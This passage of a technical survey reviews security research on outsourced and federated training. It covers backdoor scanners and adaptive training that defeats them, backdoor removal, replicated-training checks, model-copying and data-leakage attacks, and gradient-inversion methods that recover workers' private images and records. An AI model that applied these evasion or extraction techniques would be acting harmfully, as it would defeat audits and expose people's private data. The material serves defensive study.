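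That scanner has to run the suspect model, but Khilar's scanner reads only the weights. It compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it came from, measures how strongly the changes respond to each word fragment, and checks this against a few clean fine-tuned models. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked fragment belonged to the trigger phrase. The models had only a few hundred million parameters.

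Khilar then attacked the method by training the model to keep the scanner's score low while it learned the backdoor. The scanner found none of these triggers, although the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Another attack kept the backdoor training out of the layers that the scanner reads and filled them with harmless noise. This also defeated the scanner without weakening the backdoor.

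Other scanners have failed against kinds of attack their designers did not expect. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a new scanner for models that locate objects in pictures averaged 96.30% accuracy in two of its main settings, while an older scanner, ODSCAN, scored 50% in every setting, no better than chance. Choudhary and colleagues ran three scanners against their undetectable backdoor, and the scanners flagged backdoored and clean models at rates that differed by only 0.12 on average.

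Inspecting weights may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites work in which a weight-based detector separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoored models, found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the programme shifted in its later stages from detecting backdoors to limiting the harm they do.

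A clean scan is decent evidence that a careless worker hasn't planted a backdoor, but weak evidence if the worker knows which scanner the requester uses. A requester probably gains more by keeping its choice of scanner secret than by keeping its test data secret, at least against backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A requester may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it can remove one without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

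The starting point is an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, we can pick a random number $u$, use $P$ to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use $P$ again to add the two results. The $u$ cancels out. Each of the three computations has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying the inputs on which $P$ fails.

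To apply this to models, the requester first defines a source of clean models, such as its own training process. A removal method is secure if its output is essentially the same as a model drawn from that source, whichever accurate model the worker supplied. The method requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the requester can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the true labels to follow a suitably simple pattern, which the requester generally has to assume.

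The paper proves results for three kinds of pattern, the first of which involves yes-or-no features. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of parity patterns, each determined by whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of features is odd or even. If every pattern that matters has a large weight, the requester can find those patterns by querying the suspect model, because no accurate model can leave them out. The requester then estimates the weights from its own labelled examples and gets a complete clean model. This result covers shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features.

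The second method is for labels that are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a clean prediction for an input $x^*$, the requester picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two predictions to $x^*$. The points are chosen so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, and the worker can't corrupt the model's predictions on many such inputs without ruining its accuracy. The requester repeats this and takes the median of the results.

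This needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features $n$, whereas training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to $n$. However, errors grow along the line. For a final error of at most $\delta$, the supplied model must be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. If the bank scored customers on 20 features and wanted scores accurate to within 4 points, the company's model would have to be accurate to within 0.01 points. A refined version reduces this growth when the noise in the true labels is harmless.

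The third result extends the method to polynomials, but the error grows by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$, where $n$ is the number of features and $d$ is the polynomial's degree. For 20 features and degree 2, that factor is 6,400, ignoring constants.

All three methods only query the model, so they would also work on models that workers keep private. But they assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple range and that the requester knows roughly what kind of function relates inputs to answers. Incomes and addresses are not spread evenly, and whether someone repays a loan is unlikely to be a linear function of them. So the theorems show that removal without detection is possible, but the bank can't use these methods yet.

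The 2022 paper suggested a simpler method, which averages the classifier's answers over random points close to the input. It works if the worker's changes are smaller than the requester's averaging distance. A worker that knows this distance can plan for larger changes, and increasing the distance makes the classifier less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a worker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input it cares about, so their own methods use points from across the full range.

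### Running the same training on several servers

A requester that already has the training data can check the worker during training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, have several cloud companies repeat parts of the same job and look for results that don't fit. It works like this:

1. The requester divides the training into short stretches and gives all of them to a primary server.
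2. For a few randomly chosen stretches, it sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other servers as well.
3. It measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. The preferred measure, called Zest, hides parts of some reference examples and compares how the models' answers change.
4. It finds the most tightly bunched group of distances, which should be those between honest servers, and uses a statistical test to check whether the primary server's distances fit that group.

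Models from honest servers differ only through chance, such as the order of the data. A server that plants a backdoor teaches its model a second task, which moves that model away from the others. The method assumes that the requester knows the minimum share of servers that are honest, that servers don't collude, and that no two dishonest servers plant the same backdoor.

In the main experiments, eight of 16 servers were honest and the other eight each used a different attack. Over 15 runs, the method judged 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious. Even attackers who knew about Zest and which reference examples it used couldn't make their models look honest. By contrast, attackers could fool Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for finished models, just by using a lower learning rate for the poisoned data. At a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse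 missed half of the backdoored models.

The statistical test needs about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy, so with eight servers, only two can be dishonest. Another test worked with five servers, but its threshold came from those same experiments and may not work in other settings. The method also worked less well when the requester set a high learning rate, because the honest servers' results then varied too much.

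Repeating the work costs money. In one example from the paper, a full training run has 45 stretches. With eight servers, checking one stretch means running seven extra copies of it, which adds about 16% to the cost of training. If a dishonest server plants its backdoor in a single stretch, that check has a 1 in 45 chance of catching it. Checking 23 stretches raises the chance to about half but adds 3.6 times the cost of the original training. Jia and colleagues reply that a model tends to forget a backdoor planted early unless the server keeps reinforcing it, which gives the requester more chances to catch it. This is plausible, but a backdoor planted near the end has less time to fade.

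Since the requester can choose the starting weights, this approach also removes the random numbers a worker would need for the white-box backdoors of 2022. However, the requester must show its training data to every server. A bank, for example, would have to send customer records to eight cloud companies to guard against one of them. The hospital group couldn't use the method because its training data must stay in separate hospitals.

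### Checking a learner with few examples

Sometimes the requester's main problem is a shortage of labelled data. PAC verification deals with this case (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The requester, called the verifier, has a few random labelled examples. It exchanges messages with an untrusted worker, called the prover, which has more data or can ask for the label of any input it likes. At the end the verifier either rejects or outputs a model $h$ satisfying

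$$\text{err}(h) \leq \alpha \cdot \text{opt} + \varepsilon$$

where $\text{err}(h)$ is the model's error rate, $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error rate that any model of the agreed type could achieve, and $\alpha \geq 1$ and $\varepsilon$ set how much worse the verifier will tolerate. With an honest prover, the verifier must get such a model with high probability. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, must have only a small chance of getting a worse one accepted.

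An interactive proof is only useful here if the verifier needs less data than it would take to learn alone. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara et al., 2024) proves that it does for several problems with yes-or-no features, when every combination of features is equally likely. When the problem is to learn a rule that depends on only $k$ of $n$ features, the verifier needs on the order of $2^k$ examples, however large $n$ is. If a loan decision depended on five of 1,000 features, that would be 32 times some constant. When the problem is to find the $t$ parity patterns with the largest weights, the number of examples also doesn't depend on $n$.

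They also gave a protocol for functions that shallow circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates can compute. The verifier needs only random examples, but it needs a great many, and its error may be well above the best possible. Researchers had long struggled to learn these functions from random examples without a prover. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) added protocols for rules that say "yes" inside a set of intervals or rectangles, such as certain ranges of age and income. These protocols work for any distribution of inputs, so they suit a bank much better. They also proved a lower limit on the number of examples needed for one version of the problem.

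Gur and colleagues showed that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power. So the interesting protocols are those in which an honest prover can do its part in reasonable time.

In Gur and colleagues' protocols, the prover asks for the correct labels of inputs it chooses. This suits loans badly, because no company can find out whether an invented customer would have repaid. A doctor could label an invented tissue slide more easily, though the label might not mean much.

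PAC verification also limits only the average error. If the bank sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a model can meet the requirement and still give the company's answer on up to 1% of applications, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

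## Hiding the model: partial models for workers and private models with a shared proxy

The bank in the loan example could read every weight of the model it paid for, but often one side wants to keep the weights private. A company that has spent heavily on a model may not want every paid worker to have a copy, and a hospital may not want others to examine a model trained on its patients' data. The FedSlice system hides the requester's model from the workers, while the ProxyFL system hides each worker's model from everyone else.

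### A slice of the model for each worker

*FedSlice* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers crowdsourced federated learning, in which a company pays people to train its model on their private data. Ordinary federated averaging sends the whole model to every worker, so anyone who joins can take it. A worker that takes the model without contributing is called a free-rider. Free-riders can easily fake the work. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes some who subtract one recent version of the shared model from another and return the difference as if they had trained. According to *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026), some free-riders train honestly at first and stop later, which makes them harder to catch.

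FedSlice tries to leave free-riders with nothing worth taking:

1. The requester picks an ordinary network as a template and makes ten versions of each layer, called branches, with different weights.
2. It sends each worker a slice, which has one randomly chosen branch from each layer. A worker might get branch 4 of the first layer, branch 9 of the second and branch 2 of the third, and it keeps that combination throughout training.
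3. The workers train their slices on their own data and return them.
4. The requester averages each branch over the workers that trained it.
5. It connects the branches with fusion layers, which average the outputs of all ten branches in a layer and rescale the result. It then trains the whole assembly on a small public dataset.

A slice is about a tenth of the full model, and workers never see the fusion layers. Zhang and colleagues compared this with sharing the whole model, on six datasets of images and text:

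| What a dishonest worker attempts | Measure | Whole model shared | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Accuracy of the worker's model, relative to the requester's | 100% | 43.45% |
| Adversarial inputs | Attack success rate against the requester's model | Over 99% | 11.66% |
| Membership inference | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 71.91% | 51.58% |

The protection lowered the requester's accuracy by 0.2% in relative terms with ordinary federated averaging, and by 1.9% and 3.1% with two other averaging rules. Training took about 14% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at about 36 times with secure hardware and more than 1,000 times with encrypted training.

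The average for free-riding combines very different results across tasks. On CIFAR-10, slices classified 10–14% of the test images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the full model reached about 50%. On EMNIST, a handwriting dataset, slices reached 59–70% against about 80% for the full model, so a free-rider on an easy task would still get a usable model.

The result for membership inference may also depend on the task. A slice works badly without the rest of the model, which is a more likely reason for the attack's failure than the one Zhang and colleagues give. They say that honest workers' data never trained the attacker's slice, but the requester averages each branch over several workers, so those data do affect it. They tested the attack only on CIFAR-100, where slices scored between 1% and 8%, and a model that poor reveals little. The better slices on EMNIST might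 reveal more.

Workers can also pool their slices. For a model with three layers and ten branches per layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would take about 39 colluding workers on average to collect every branch. They note that a crowdsourcing company can't easily check who its workers are, so one person might register 39 times. Even ten colluders would hold about 6.5 of the ten branches in each layer on average, although they would have to train their own fusion layers.

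FedSlice doesn't stop a free-rider from getting paid, so the requester still has to detect fake updates. FedSlice also gives each worker more influence over the branches it trains. With 100 workers and ten branches per layer, about ten workers train each branch, so one dishonest worker contributes about a tenth of the average instead of a hundredth. The requester can apply robust aggregation to each branch, but it has far fewer updates to compare.

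The method suits workers who want money and have no use for the model. The hospitals in the tissue-scan example want the classifier, so a slice of it would be a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the requester is trustworthy. *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by having the server give workers only a degraded version of its model.

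### A private model and a public proxy

*Decentralized Federated Learning through Proxy Model Sharing* (Kalra, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProxyFL, a method for institutions such as hospitals that want to learn from each other without giving up control of their models. It has no central requester. Each institution trains a private model, which it uses itself and doesn't share, and a proxy, which it sends to other institutions. The private models can have any architecture, but all the proxies must have the same one.

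The two models learn from the hospital's data and from each other. If $f$ is the private model and $h$ the proxy, training minimises

$$L_{private} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f) + \alpha\,\text{KL}(f \,\|\, h)$$

$$L_{proxy} = (1-\beta)\,\text{CE}(h) + \beta\,\text{KL}(h \,\|\, f)$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from the other's. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much each model learns from the other.

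After each round of training, a hospital sends its proxy to one other hospital and receives one in return, which replaces its own. Its private model then learns from the new proxy. The partner changes from round to round, so what one hospital has learned can reach eight hospitals in three rounds.

Because the proxy leaves the building, the hospital trains it with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what an output can reveal about any one record. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs of the training procedure $M$,

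$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. The hospital achieves this privacy by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum. The private model trains without noise, which makes it more accurate.

Kalra and colleagues tested ProxyFL on three standard image datasets, on endoscopy images, and on lymph-node slides from four medical centres. In the lymph-node task, the model had to decide whether a patch cut from a slide contained a tumour, and each centre had between 2,338 and 2,937 patches for training. ProxyFL's accuracy was 0.808, compared with 0.786 for federated averaging, 0.734 for centres training alone and 0.905 for one model trained on the pooled data. Results varied a lot between centres and runs, with a standard deviation of 0.075 for ProxyFL.

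The comparison with training alone probably overstates ProxyFL's advantage. Only the private models in ProxyFL and in one similar method trained without noise. Centres working alone trained with it, although a centre that shares nothing doesn't need it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ProxyFL still beat training alone when nobody added noise, but Kalra and colleagues don't report that comparison for the slides.

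The centres' privacy budgets ($\varepsilon$) ranged from 2.08 to 2.36, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. One patch could therefore change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 8 to 11. Kalra and colleagues point out that protection is weaker for a patient who contributed several patches.

The calculation also seems to leave out the private model's influence on the proxy, so the real guarantee may be weaker than the stated budget. It assumes that a record affects only its own gradient, which the hospital has limited in size. But the proxy also learns from the private model, which has trained on every record without noise, so one record can affect the proxy's gradients on all the other records.

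### Adversarial inputs that transfer

Hiding the weights stops an attacker from copying them or using them to compute adversarial examples. But an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, so an attacker can craft examples on a substitute model.

In ordinary federated learning, a malicious worker already has a model similar to its victims'. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, let each worker adapt the shared model to its own data. One malicious worker then used its version to make adversarial images and attack the other workers' models. Without a defence, the victims' models classified fewer than 1% of these images correctly, even when workers had different mixes of classes.

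The attack worked less well when the attacker's weights were further from the victim's. Xiong and colleagues explain this with a bound on the difference in loss between the two models on an adversarial input $x'$ with correct label $y$:

$$|\ell(w_A; x', y) - \ell(w_V; x', y)| \leq \iota\,\|w_A - w_V\|$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the attacker's and victim's weights, and $\iota$ is a constant that limits how quickly the loss can change. Workers in this system restart from the same weights every round, so their models never get very far apart.

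FedSlice's 11.66% is much lower, but Zhang and colleagues used a standard attack designed for a model whose weights the attacker has. Some newer attacks are designed specifically to transfer from one model to another, and *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) notes that these succeed nearly 100% of the time on undefended models. Slices might protect less well against them.

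ProxyFL lets hospitals choose different architectures, and Kalra and colleagues suggest that this may improve security. Andreina and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10. Three, five or seven workers trained separate models on separate shares of the data and averaged their predictions. When the workers also chose their own architectures and training methods, the combined model classified 66–73% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 31–37% for ordinary ensembles, whose members all trained on the full dataset. The separate models were less accurate on clean images, at 82–85% compared with 88–94% for the ordinary ensembles.

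In a statistical analysis of all the runs, using different architectures added only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Andreina and colleagues attribute a gain of 34.5 points to each worker tuning its own settings, such as the learning rate. However, those workers also trained on separate data, unlike the ordinary ensembles, so part of the gain may come from the data. The gain also disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary ensembles already resisted most of the attacks.

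A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on an unusual architecture to protect its private model. It could instead train the model on correctly labelled adversarial images. With this defence and an input filter, Xiong and colleagues raised accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images to 80–85% when workers had similar data, but only to 50–57% when their data differed. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy reached 25–36% when workers' data differed.

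### Copying a model from its answers

Anyone who can query a hidden model can train a copy to give the same answers. Some forms of federated learning supply those answers automatically. In logit-based federated learning, workers keep their models private and send the server their predictions on a set of public examples as logits, which are a model's raw scores for each class. The server averages the predictions, and the workers learn from the average.

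Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* how the server can use these scores to copy a worker's model. The server trains its own model to match the worker's scores from recent rounds, giving later rounds more weight. It doesn't need to know the worker's architecture or data. The attack improved on earlier ones by up to 4 percentage points.

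The public examples don't have to resemble the private ones. In one experiment, ten workers had photographs of house numbers, while the public images showed animals and vehicles. The copy still learned to recognize house numbers, because the scores contain information about how the worker's model separates its classes. Wan and colleagues' theory suggests that copies improve as the public data become more like the private data. This similarity also makes the training itself work better.

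Their defence adds noise to the score of one class, chosen to disrupt the copying as much as possible. They report a better balance between privacy and accuracy than earlier defences. But in each round a worker adds the same amount to that class's score for every public example, so a server that knew about the defence might be able to estimate the shift and subtract it.

### What shared predictions reveal about the data

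Shared predictions can also expose the training data. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) trained a model on pictures that included more cats and trucks than other classes. When they showed it horses, it gave "horse" an average probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07. Its predictions were skewed towards the classes it had seen most often.

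A server can exploit this to estimate the share of each class in a worker's data by averaging the worker's predictions over public examples drawn evenly from all the classes. In one CIFAR-10 test with ten workers, the estimate for the worst class was off by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for random guesses. The KL divergence from the true shares was 0.10, compared with 0.66 for guessing. In the hospital example, the group could estimate what proportion of each hospital's scans are cancerous.

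Membership inference works here too. The server adds a record to the public set and compares the worker's prediction on it with those of models that never trained on it. A worker that trained on the record tends to make a more confident prediction.

A malicious server may even recover images. In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) trained a network to turn predictions into images, using the gap in confidence between the server's model and a worker's. The network reconstructed private faces on every dataset they tried, with a high success rate. ProxyFL avoids this channel because hospitals exchange proxies and need no public dataset, though the proxies are safe only as far as the privacy guarantee holds.

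### Training that leaves nobody with the full weights

In FedSlice, the requester still has the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which no party does. The aim is to let volunteers train a large model together and earn money from its use, which won't work if anyone can take the weights.

Their system divides the network into stages of a few consecutive layers and gives each participant one. An attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected all the stages. To prevent this, the system regularly changes the weights of neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out.

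Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 2 and the next begins by multiplying by 3, for a product of 6. The first stage multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5, giving 10 and 0.6. Later they repeat this with 4 in place of 5, giving 40 and 0.15. The product is still 6 each time, but an attacker who combines the old 10 with the new 0.15 gets 1.5. The real system does this with large random matrices, which the participants then delete.

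When Long and colleagues combined layers of a billion-parameter language model from different points in training, the result performed about as badly as an untrained network. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. The method's changes added only 1.6% to training time. All the tests ran on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest.

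The attacker's chance of collecting a matching set also depends heavily on how many machines it controls. For a model with ten stages, ten copies of each, and weights that change every 30 seconds, the paper's approximate formula gives an attacker with 1% of the machines about an even chance of collecting a matching set within a month. With 0.1% of the machines, the chance would be negligible.

Splitting up the model doesn't hide the training data. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) put an attacker in the third of six stages while a user fine-tuned a public language model on private text. The attacker fed public text through the original model and trained a second model to recover that text from the values that reached the third stage. It then applied the second model to the values from the private training. With GPT2-XL,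 it recovered 62% of the private email addresses exactly.

Long and colleagues' random changes would make those values harder to read. But if training started from a public model, a participant could probably work out the changes by comparing its own weights with the published ones.

### What the other side can no longer check

Hiding a worker's model from the requester protects dishonest workers as well as honest ones, because the requester can only test the model's answers and can't scan its weights for a backdoor. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a worker can give any classifier a backdoor that no practical set of queries would reveal.

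In ProxyFL this matters less at first, because each hospital uses a private model that it trained itself and can inspect the proxies it receives. But Kalra and colleagues assume that everyone takes part in good faith. A hospital could send a poisoned proxy, and another hospital's private model would then learn from it. If the second hospital later offered its model to others without showing the weights, they could not inspect it for the damage.

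FedSlice's workers can't tell what the full model does or how well it works, and they have to trust that the requester hasn't altered their slices to extract their data.

Nobody can inspect the whole network of an unextractable model, not even the people who trained it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out safety evaluations that need the weights, and that it could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a shutdown. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results, but participants would still have to rely on the model's answers.

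## Altering the model sent to workers in order to recover their training data

In federated averaging, a worker trains whatever weights the requester sends. In active gradient inversion, a dishonest requester can choose weights that make the update contain copies of the worker's training examples. Passive gradient inversion only involves analysing the updates, without altering the weights, and it usually fails once a worker computes its update from a batch of 64 or more examples.

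Two well-known active attacks, *Robbing the Fed* (2022) and LOKI (2024), added layers to the network, a change that a worker could notice if it knew what network it had agreed to train. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovered training images by changing only the weights. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier attacks that also left the architecture unchanged. ARES stands out because it recovers many images at once, very accurately, and the requester needs no sample of similar data to prepare it.

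### Recovering an input by division

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all of the layer's inputs. Neuron $i$ multiplies the inputs $h$ by its weights $W_i$ and adds a number $b_i$, its bias:

$$z_i = W_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A ReLU neuron is active only when $z_i$ is positive. To train the network, the worker calculates how the loss $L$ would change with each weight and bias. These rates of change are the gradients. If $\gamma_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$, then

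$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \gamma_i h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \gamma_i$$

Changing the bias changes $z_i$ by the same amount, while changing a weight changes $z_i$ in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Dividing the gradient for the weights by the gradient for the bias therefore cancels $\gamma_i$ and leaves $h$, the layer's input.

Suppose a scan has only two pixels, with values 0.2 and 0.7, and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5. The update contains weight gradients of 0.10 and 0.35 and a bias gradient of 0.5. The requester divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the pixel values, 0.2 and 0.7.

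This works only if a single example activates the neuron. Suppose a second scan, with pixels 0.8 and 0.1 and a $\gamma_i$ of 0.25, activates it too. The gradients add up to 0.30 and 0.375 for the weights and 0.75 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 0.4 and 0.5, a blend of the two scans.

The requester can still separate the two scans if another neuron responds to the second scan alone, with the same $\gamma$ of 0.25. Subtracting that neuron's gradients from the first neuron's leaves 0.10, 0.35 and 0.5, and dividing these recovers the first scan. *Robbing the Fed* and ARES therefore set the weights and biases so that neighbouring neurons respond to almost the same examples, ideally differing by just one.

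### From inner values back to images

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have fully connected layers only near the end. Division there returns the values that enter the fully connected layer, not the picture. *Robbing the Fed* avoided this by adding a new fully connected layer at the front. ARES instead reconstructs the picture from the values that enter the later layer.

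This is difficult because ReLU discards negative values, and there may be fewer usable values than pixels, so many different pictures could have produced them. Gong and colleagues treat the earlier layers as a roughly linear measurement of the picture. They then use compressed sensing, a set of methods for reconstructing simple signals from few measurements. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but a much smaller number of wave patterns describes it well. If $\alpha$ lists the strengths of those patterns, the attack looks for the $\alpha$ that minimises

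$$\|\alpha\|_1 + \|h - \mu(A\alpha + b)\|_2$$

The first term favours pictures made of few patterns. The second measures how badly a candidate picture fits the recovered values $h$. The matrix $A$ combines the wave patterns with the network's weights, $b$ is the bias, and $\mu$ is a scaling factor for the linear approximation. The error falls with more measurements and rises with more complex pictures and layers that are less linear.

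The attack assumes that the requester can set every weight and bias, that the network has a fully connected layer with ReLU or a similar activation function, and that workers scale their inputs in the standard way. The data must also have a simple description of this kind, as most images, speech and text do. The main tests used four-layer networks, which are small for image work. Gong and colleagues leave networks with a different basic structure to future research.

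### How much ARES recovered

The table gives the quality of the recovered images as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, averaged over each batch. At 20 dB, the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and each further 20 dB divides it by ten. Above about 54 dB, the error is less than half a brightness level in an ordinary image, so the copy is practically exact. The figures in brackets are for the best of seven earlier attacks.

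| Images | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 105.3 (21.6) | 94.2 (21.1) | 42.4 (13.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 (21.3) | 90.5 (17.2) | 37.1 (15.1) |
| ImageNet | 104.9 (19.1) | 90.7 (19.0) | 41.6 (14.9) |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 120.9 (15.3) | 70.0 (22.2) | 37.7 (15.0) |
| Lung and colon tissue slides | 106.6 (17.7) | 67.4 (16.6) | 33.1 (15.1) |

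The averages for batches of 256 could combine near-perfect copies with images inseparably blended with others. The comparison also puts *Robbing the Fed* at a disadvantage, because Gong and colleagues ran it without the extra front layer it normally relies on. Scale-MIA, a stronger attack, uses some of the training data to prepare a decoder. It reached 27–29 dB on CIFAR-10 at every batch size up to 256, still well below ARES.

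On recordings of spoken digits, ARES averaged 58.6 dB with batches of 32 and 45.8 dB with batches of 64. It also worked when workers took several training steps before returning an update. In that setting, its PSNR on a convolutional network was about twice that of *Robbing the Fed*, but the test used batches of only eight images.

### Noise, compression and secure aggregation

Differential privacy reduced the quality of the copies. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 10$, the recovered ImageNet pictures had a quality of about 20 dB, which is noisy but often good enough to recognise what a picture shows. This budget is a weak guarantee, since it allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. Gong and colleagues report that smaller budgets made training much less accurate.

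Workers can also compress their updates by storing each number with fewer bits or by sending only the largest entries. Heavier compression made the recovered copies worse, but on a convolutional network ARES still achieved five times the PSNR of *Robbing the Fed* when workers used fewer bits and three times when they sent fewer entries. Altering the training images didn't help much either, because the requester recovered the altered versions at an average PSNR of 86.8 dB.

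With secure aggregation, the requester sees only the sum of the workers' updates. To get around this, Gong and colleagues borrowed an idea from LOKI and sent each of ten workers different weights, arranged so that the workers' contributions stayed separate in the sum. The recovered images averaged 53.7 dB with 320 images in total and 51.9 dB with 640. Workers could detect this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights they received, because an honest requester sends everyone the same model.

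### When workers train only the last layers

A requester can train a network on public images, then freeze most of it. The workers train only the last few layers, called the classification head, which turn the network's internal description of an image into a label. This looks safer because the workers' updates contain no gradients from the layers nearest the image.

*MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) showed that a requester can still recover images. The attack uses division to recover the network's internal descriptions of the images, then searches for an image that produces each description. The search often ends with the wrong image, because an ordinary network can give almost the same description to very different images. The requester reduces this problem by first training the network to resist adversarial examples, which makes different images produce clearly different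 descriptions.

The attack extracted descriptions for 26–37% of the images in a batch of 512 and about 80% in a batch of eight. Its reconstructions averaged 17–25 dB, compared with roughly 5–14 dB for three earlier attacks under the same restrictions. These reconstructions are much rougher than ARES's, but the attack was tested on more realistic networks, including ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer.

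The public images needn't look much like the private ones. Networks the requester prepared on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles recovered retina photographs at 28–30 dB and blood cell images at about 25 dB. A hospital therefore can't assume its scans are safe just because the requester has none.

Differential privacy stopped this attack at $\varepsilon = 10$, but at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ the requester still recovered 25–50% of the images in a batch of eight. Dabholkar and colleagues object that a small $\varepsilon$ makes updates too inaccurate for useful training, but this depends on the task and on how workers add the noise. For example, federated averaging with noise still worked fairly well on the lymph-node slides in the ProxyFL experiments.

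### Knowing which records are genuine

A false row in a recovered table of ages, working hours and incomes may look as plausible as a real one, whereas a requester can often tell by eye whether a recovered photograph makes sense. *No More Guessing* solves this problem for fully connected networks with an attack in which the requester keeps the agreed architecture and needs to know only the range of each input.

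The attack places the worker's records along a line and uses the neurons' thresholds to cut the line into slices. For each slice, the requester can calculate a weighted sum of the records inside it. In the next round, the requester cuts the slices that contain records into thinner ones and randomly changes the weights in the last layer.

Suppose a slice contains one record, (0.4, 0.8). The first round might return half of it, (0.2, 0.4), and the next round a quarter, (0.1, 0.2), which points in the same direction. If the slice contained two different records, the random change would almost certainly change the proportions in which they are mixed, and the sum would point in a new direction. The requester can therefore confirm that it has isolated a single record, then use the bias gradients to find the multiplier and recover the record exactly. It can also work out the answer attached to the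 record, such as the person's income.

In one experiment, a worker held 2,048 census records from California. The attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. An earlier attack took 20 rounds even at its best setting. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 genuine records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

The worker in this experiment used its whole dataset and took a single training step in every round. A phone that joins one round in a hundred would be a harder target than a hospital that joins them all. *No More Guessing* leaves differential privacy and other defences largely untested.

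### What a worker can check

The simplest protection is to fix the architecture in advance. In *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025), this takes almost no effort, because a worker loads the requester's weights into its own copy of the network, and standard software either reports an error or ignores any layers that don't belong there. Dabholkar and colleagues suggest a checksum of the network's structure, and a signed manifest like the one in Cortex-FL would also work.

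These checks stop *Robbing the Fed* in its original form, but they don't catch altered weights, because the weights have to change every round. They also work only if the agreed architecture was harmless. In MAUI, the requester replaces the classification head before the workers start training. Such replacements are normal when someone adapts a public model, so the workers might well agree to the new head and sign it.

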